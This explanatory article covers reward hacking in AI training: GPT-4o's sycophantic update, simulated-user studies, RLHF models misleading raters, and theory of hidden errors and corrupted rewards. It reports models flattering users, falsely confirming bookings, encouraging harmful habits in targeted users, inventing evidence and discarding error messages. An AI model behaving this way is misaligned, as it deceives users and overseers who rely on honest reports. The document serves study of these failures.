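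### How an added reward can outweigh the main one

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

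OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented scores can show the effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the primary reward and w on predicted thumbs-up feedback, the honest answer totals 1.0 + 0.4w and the flattering one totals 0.6 + 0.9w.

| Thumbs weight (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
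|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The flattering answer earns the higher total reward once w exceeds 0.8, even though the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher on the primary reward.

A small advantage in total reward can greatly change behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that maximises reward subject to a KL penalty. If only two answers are possible, training multiplies the odds of the flattering one by e^(βΔ), where Δ is its reward advantage and β is the strength of optimisation. With w = 1, the advantage is 0.1, so a model that flattered 10 percent of the time before training would do so about 23 percent of the time at β = 10 and 69 percent at β = 30.

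OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not blame the thumbs reward alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have been enough to make the model sycophantic. In the invented example, a thumbs weight of 0.6 gives the flattering answer an advantage of 0.30, which is too small to overcome the primary reward. Another change that favours flattery by 0.15 would also be too weak alone, but the two together give an advantage of 0.45, which is enough for the flattering answer to win.

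Memory may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Other accounts emphasize user feedback more. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the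 thumbs reward, so how much the reward contributed remains unknown.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's standard tests before the launch covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, discourages it.

OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different groups of users and compare the results. The version that became the April update was known internally as HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

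OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion stayed outside the formal test results, but the latter account suggests that the testers had a fairly specific concern.

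The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite these subjective objections, citing the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and complaints began right away. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

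OpenAI carried out the override quickly once it decided to, but the version it restored, from late March, was still sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the restored version. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

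### Why the A/B test could not catch the problem

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage. The first two measure users' approval, as the new reward did, so they were not an independent check on it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. In the invented example, a test based on thumbs alone would choose the flattering answer, 0.9 to 0.4, whatever weights OpenAI had used in training.

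Flattery may also increase daily use, which is a separate measurement. Meta researchers found a similar link in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of Love reactions on a user's first day went with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is a correlation, and satisfied users may simply be more likely both to leave Love reactions and to return.

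Han and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a Love reaction, and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). In a live test, Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent when the new score had a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent when it had a weight of 0.3. But the models' helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The answers became more bubbly, and over-optimised models repeatedly ended them with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

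A live test that counted only Love reactions would have ranked the 0.3 version first, but the separate scores revealed its drawbacks. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on Love reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live use. The score therefore predicts approval very well, but this does not show that approved answers are better for users. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to decide on releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

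The expert testers gave OpenAI the more independent evidence, because they judged the model's behaviour against OpenAI's stated values and their opinions did not affect the thumbs reward. Their objection was vague and included no numbers, which probably made it easier to overrule.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised several changes in its account of 2 May:

- It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
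- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would improve its offline and A/B tests, add tests for sycophancy and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. A single flattering answer is less likely to raise a long-term measure, but such measures are hard to train on. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep returning, are much harder to predict from individual answers.

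OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results from the new tests. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. OpenAI also reported preliminary figures from real use, in which the main model was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less often for paying users.

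These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the tests missed the same kinds of sycophancy as that score, they would overstate the improvement. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an online commentary, accepts that less blatant flattery is better in the short term but warns that training against visible cases may eventually produce flattery that users do not notice.

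Some outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. That same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the number of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. Both results concern users in distress, but a sycophantic model can mislead other users too.

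It is harder to tell whether testers' objections now have more influence. Complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar manner suggest that personality problems were still reaching the public. Commercial pressure had also grown. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

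### How much do people reward agreement?

Agreeing with a user is often right, so counting how often people prefer agreeable answers can exaggerate the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

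| Dataset | Who judged the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. This makes it less convincing to explain flattery simply by saying that people generally like agreement and human feedback teaches models to provide it. The exception in Chatbot Arena is more relevant to ChatGPT because its voters judge answers to their own prompts, as people who click a thumbs button do. The preference for agreement in that dataset was also larger in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

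Shapira and colleagues conjectured that rewards favour sycophancy more when the feedback comes from the person who wrote the prompt. A user with a mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not hold that belief. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the overall figures do not, since HH-RLHF shows the larger preference. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them does not properly test the conjecture.

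A weak average preference for agreement can still cause problems on particular prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

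Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the two-answer example, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in flattery is 0.1, equal to the flattering answer's advantage. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises both false claims and agreement with them, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but did not train a model with it.

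Replacing human ratings with an automated judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a judge whose grading rules emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge had been told to suppress those values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

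Studies disagree about whether post-training causes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to a common test that counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. A model may change its answer because the objection has a strong effect or because it held the answer only weakly. The paper argues that post-training mostly affects how firmly the model holds its answer.

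### Training on simulated users

About six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how strongly training on user ratings could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used language models to simulate users. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, the simulated users rated its answers, and training made the best-rated answers more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

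The model learned different tactics in four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted approval for harmful habits. The model learned to encourage them, even in drug use and violence.
- A booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of making it.
- Other users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The model learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
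- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The false booking confirmation is reward tampering in the broad sense, because it changes what the rater believes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" and use "tampering" only for deeper, more lasting influence. They also concede that the rewards for risky behaviour in the third setting were unrealistic.

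Many real users would object to a therapist who encouraged an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The background notes described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the notes did not explicitly call the users gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

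Such targeting would barely change average ratings. If manipulation raised the ratings of 2 percent of users from 0.3 to 0.9, the overall average would rise by only 0.012. The GPT-4o update was easier to notice because its flattery was so widespread that people complained publicly within days.

The first of two remedies Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried was to mix conventional safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75 percent of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on user ratings often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

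The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, a behaviour the filter was less likely to recognise.

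All of these users were simulated, so the experiments cannot measure how many real people would reward such behaviour. Similar problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one small model. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because a model usually has no information about who will rate it, but it can still mislead them by exploiting weaknesses that many people share.

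## Human raters misled by the behaviour they rate

In a 2017 experiment, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. Instead of grasping the object, the hand hovered in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Users may give flattery a thumbs-up simply because they enjoy it, but these raters had no such motive to approve the hovering.

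*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method, which suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify. The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the model's scores. The person then compares new clips, mainly ones for which the model's predictions are uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

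To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that a person prefers a clip with return G₁ to a clip with return G₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

If the returns are equal, the person picks each clip half the time. If the first clip's return is one point higher, the person picks it 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the choices people made.

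Suppose raters prefer a real grasp to a clear miss 95 percent of the time. If hovering looks the same as grasping from where the camera was placed, they will also prefer hovering to a miss 95 percent of the time. The reward model then has to give both the same score, even if it receives the exact positions of the hand and the object. Hovering is presumably easier to learn, so the agent had little reason to learn to grasp.

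The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. OpenAI says this addressed the problem, but did not publish the raters' error rates before and after the change. The researchers also had to notice the trick before they could choose a suitable cue, since lines that show depth would not help a rater tell a firm grip from a loose one.

### More convincing wrong answers

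Developers train chat models in much the same way, with written answers instead of clips, and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether RLHF makes models better at persuading people that wrong answers are right.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers screened out careless candidates and paid more for correct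 judgements. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Llama-2-7B answered the reading questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote the programs, both small models by current standards. For reading, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

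The table shows results before and after RLHF. The first pair of columns covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Rater error rate, before | Rater error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
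| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by about 24 percentage points with either of the rewards used in the reading task and by 18 points in programming, while the models' accuracy barely improved. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

The reading model had become better at inventing evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. It also selected misleading quotations from the passage and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic. Raters then relied more on running tests, and some incorrect programs passed all three to five tests a rater wrote.

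Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, so the problem seems to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### A critique of the reading experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presented its training as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not assess whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage. The critics had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that nearly nine in ten lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model being trained could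 therefore usually only guess and then argue persuasively for its answer.

With the general reward model, the critics reproduced the original pattern of reward rising during training while accuracy slipped. They then gave both networks the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored only the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or the original prompts as well as on the missing text.

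Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two experiments. In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said they had withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and that shortening inputs is common in practice. The critics point out that the original paper mentions neither choice.

The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a reward unable to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones can produce arguments that mislead even people who have the passage in front of them.

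The programming result may be more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which might have encouraged dense programs. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they did not test it. With only ten raters, the increase in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

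### The return a rater believes in

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically why such failures can occur even when raters reason sensibly. In their model, the agent knows everything that happens, but the rater sees only part of it. The rater's "believed return" is the average return of all the event sequences that could have produced what they saw, weighted by how likely each seems. The rater's choices depend on believed returns, so RLHF trains the agent to raise those instead of true returns.

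For a policy π, let J(π) be the expected true return and B(π) the expected believed return. Let O(π) be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the return, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and let U(π) be the average underestimate. Then

B(π) = J(π) + O(π) − U(π).

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimate O and a higher believed return B.
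- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimate U but also a lower true return J. The agent gives up real value to make its work look as good as it is.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF favours a worse policy over the truly best one, as long as the same events always look the same to the rater. The favoured policy has a higher B and a lower J, so by the equation its O − U must be higher. Either O is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or U is lower, which is overjustification.

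In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater reads a log of the results. The agent can add a short instruction to the CUDA command to discard error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent hid a failure. With a 1-point penalty for hiding errors, the returns are:

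| What happened | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Drivers only, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |

The believed return of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If the agent shows its errors, its true and believed expected returns are both (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. If it hides them, its true expected return is (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but raters believe it is (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. Raters overestimate the return by 1.5 points on average, which makes this deceptive inflation.

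The rater in this example is already quite suspicious, but would have to be more than 5/6 (about 83 percent) sure that a missing message means a hidden failure to remove the incentive. Above that threshold, silence looks worse than an open error. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But if the rater is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping has a believed return of −4.4. Openly attempting to install CUDA has a true and believed return of −2.5. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, only to show that it is not hiding anything. This overjustification lowers the true return by 3.5 points.

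A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved could avoid both mistakes. The rater would know that an agent trained to hide errors never stops after installing the drivers, and so would treat every silent log as a failure. Hiding errors would then have no advantage. In practice, the policy keeps changing during training, and the rater has to infer its behaviour from the same incomplete logs.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

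Raters make many careless mistakes, some of which cancel out over a large dataset. The formula for comparing clips already allows for random choices. If a rater prefers the better clip 73 percent of the time, 10,000 comparisons will give a figure very close to 73 percent, from which the reward model can recover the one-point difference between the clips. Random choices slow learning but don't change what the reward model eventually learns.

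When raters all lack the same information, their mistakes do not cancel out. In the CUDA example, the hidden failure's true return is one point lower than the visible one's, so a fully informed rater would prefer it only 27 percent of the time. A rater who sees only the logs believes its return is two points higher and prefers it 88 percent of the time. Collecting more comparisons from such raters gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value, and a majority vote among five of them would favour the hidden failure about 99 percent of the time.

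Raters in the programming task seem to have made many of the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between different raters' judgements, but only 0.49 between the raters' judgements and correctness. If the raters had erred independently, their judgements would have correlated with each other at only about 0.24 (0.49 squared).

The rise in errors was spread across most raters. After RLHF, the error rate went up for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming.

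Noise can also do damage when data are scarce. A reward model trained on only a few comparisons of an unusual behaviour may overrate it by chance, and training will then push the policy towards that behaviour. More comparisons can correct this error if raters can see what is wrong with the behaviour.

### More time and better views

The three-minute time limit is an obvious possible cause of the raters' errors in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which few people can read in that time. The raters used all the time they had. Groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the dataset's correct answers, so careful readers can evidently answer the questions.

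Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study does not show how much extra time would help. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes in judging them. Extra time also cannot supply missing evidence, so a rater could not find an error message in the CUDA log if the agent had discarded it.

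Adding cameras addresses this problem when something blocks the view. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes a robot hand called Dactyl, whose neural network used three cameras to locate an object even when one view was blocked or ambiguous. Hovering would be less likely to create a misleading view from all three cameras at once. But the cameras fed a network, and the work did not measure whether extra views make human raters more accurate.

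A record of errors that a software agent cannot switch off serves the same purpose as another camera, but raters need time to read it. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent can switch on detailed logging to prove that it installed a package, but the rater would rather not read the long output. If the rater is sceptical enough of a short log, the agent learns to produce the long one anyway.

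Developers could also leave the rater's view unchanged and correct for what the rater cannot see. If they know what the rater believes after reading each log, they can fit a reward model that accounts for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had learned a suboptimal policy. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attribute one of those results to luck.

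In the remaining case, the CUDA example with a 50 percent success rate, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. A reward model could give a very high score to success with errors discarded and a low score to ordinary success, and still predict every rating perfectly. An agent trained on those scores would keep discarding errors. Unlike rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, the rewards that fit these ratings do not all have the same best policy.

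### Tests, critics and debate

The programmers in the study could run the code they were judging, but this exposed a bug only if they chose a test that triggered it. If a program fails on 5 percent of inputs, three randomly chosen tests will expose the bug about 14 percent of the time, and 34 tests, the average number per problem in the benchmark, will do so about 83 percent of the time. Bugs are even harder to find in a program trained to pass simple tests, because it tends to fail on inputs that people don't think to try.

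Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. On programs from ordinary RLHF, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing. A tool that performs well on planted deception may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing without being deliberately trained to do so.

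AI critics could help raters by pointing out errors. Wen and colleagues cite several studies of this and related help, including automatically generated tests and debates between models. They note that Saunders and colleagues tested written critiques on subtle, misleading errors in 2022, but that most of the work lacks such tests. It is therefore still largely unknown how well this help works against a model that has learned to sound right.

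The results for debate are mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate did help. Khan and colleagues also used a tool that checked whether quotations appeared in the passage. This tool would have exposed the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but not a genuine quotation taken out of context. An opposing debater might supply the context if it had read the passage.

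Critics and debaters can remove a blind spot only if they have evidence that the rater lacks. A critic with access to the agent's commands could point out the instruction to discard errors, but one with only the log has no more evidence than the rater of what is missing from it. If developers also reward critics for persuading raters, the critics may learn to raise convincing objections to correct work.

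The agent often has the missing information, so a rater could ask it whether an error occurred, but Lang and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to get reliable answers to such questions. They also suggest combining many quick ratings based on partial views with a few more laborious ones based on everything that happened. In the CUDA example, half of the installations fail, so inspecting ten attempts in full would miss the hidden errors only about one time in a thousand. If the agent hid errors in only 1 percent of attempts, the same inspection would miss them about 90 percent of the time.

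## Plausibility checks on a reward that may be corrupted

The log in the CUDA example was accurate but incomplete. Sensors and records can also be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They ask when an agent could still learn what its designers want.

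In their model, every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)),

where C is the corruption function. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In an ordinary room, it returns the true reward unchanged. Taking more readings in the shower would not correct the error. The researchers measure an agent's regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards.

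If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function produces exactly the same readings. An agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two environments always add up to 1 per step. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The house robot, for example, cannot learn from anything it observes whether the shower readings are false and the readings for baking cakes correct, or the other way round.

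Designers usually know more than this. Everitt and colleagues next assume that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where the designers built the robot, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats readings only as evidence, without trying to maximise them, can fail almost completely. After visiting every state, it settles on the one whose reading best suggests a high true reward, and if that reading is false, further visits will not reveal it. With 25 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, its average regret approaches 0.96 out of a maximum of 1 in some environments.

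### Judging a state from elsewhere

The robot has difficulty because it can learn the reward for being in the shower only while it is there. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the readings taken there. An ordinary agent, which reads each room's reward only from inside that room, gets 0 in the first and 1 in the second. These readings rule out only one possibility, that the true reward is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, because both readings would then be false.

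Now suppose the agent can check both rewards from either room, and gets 0 and 1 each time. The true rewards must be 0 and 1, since any other answer would mean both rooms had given a false reading. If the rooms' readings had disagreed, the agent would have needed a third room to decide between them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can get from any state to any other and if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

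- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q different states.

Under the second condition, at most q of the reports are false, so the true ones form a majority and all agree. The theorem guarantees only that the average learning time is finite. The proof uses a random exploration policy, and its upper limit for a 5 × 5 grid with five actions is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A practical system would have to collect the reports more efficiently.

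Careful human evaluations can satisfy the first condition if the agent receives them back in the laboratory. Learning by watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mostly give information about states near the current one.

The theorem also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a judgement, not on the state being judged. This assumption fits a wet sensor but not the raters misled by the hovering robot hand, because the same video would have misled them wherever they watched it.

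### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source of judgements can limit the damage by optimising less. A quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Taylor (2016), picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, instead of going to the state with the highest. Random choice helps because a corrupt state is often the one with the highest observed reward. Random choice would make no difference if corrupt states were scattered at random among the others.

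With the best threshold, average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²,

where n is the number of states. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. The guarantee requires that good states be common (at least half must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, for example) and that the agent can stay wherever it likes.

The researchers tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action.

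| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of about 0.92. An agent that chose evenly between the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilising agents came close to these averages with two or four goals but scored well below them with one, especially at the higher thresholds. The paper does not explain this shortfall. Their results also varied widely between runs, as expected of agents that settle on a single tile and sometimes pick the wrong one.

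The guarantee does not cover these grids, because most of their tiles are poor. The experiment therefore suggests the method can help even where its assumptions fail, but it did not test whether agents can recover the true reward from second opinions.

Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilising agent in CoastRunners could give up about 20 percent of its score and choose from a wide range of winning policies. But choosing among whole policies is harder than choosing among tiles, because the policies have to earn their reward in different states. Otherwise, the agent may choose among many routes to the same lagoon. The version of the method that handles this problem estimates the value of every stationary policy, and the researchers describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

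### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of second opinions to single actions. As in TAMER, a supervisor scores individual actions and the agent trains with a discount factor of zero. But unlike in TAMER, the supervisor scores a different action from the one the agent carries out.

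Suppose an agent can either do its work, which the supervisor would score 1, or press a button, which the supervisor would score 0. The button adds 10 points to the next score. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 0 + 10 = 10 points and working earns 1, so the agent learns to press the button.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks about the other, and the score changes only the probability of the action it asked about. If the agent presses the button with probability p, the average scores are

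- 1 + 10p for questions about working
- 10p for questions about the button.

Pressing the button raises both scores equally, so working still scores one point higher whatever p is. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under such corruption, the average policy update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted scores.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. If the button instead added 10 points only to scores for pressing it, questions about working would earn 1 point and questions about the button would still average 10p. Pressing it would then look better once p exceeded 0.1. The researchers suspect that the method would still work if the agent rarely took such self-promoting actions, but leave the analysis to future work.

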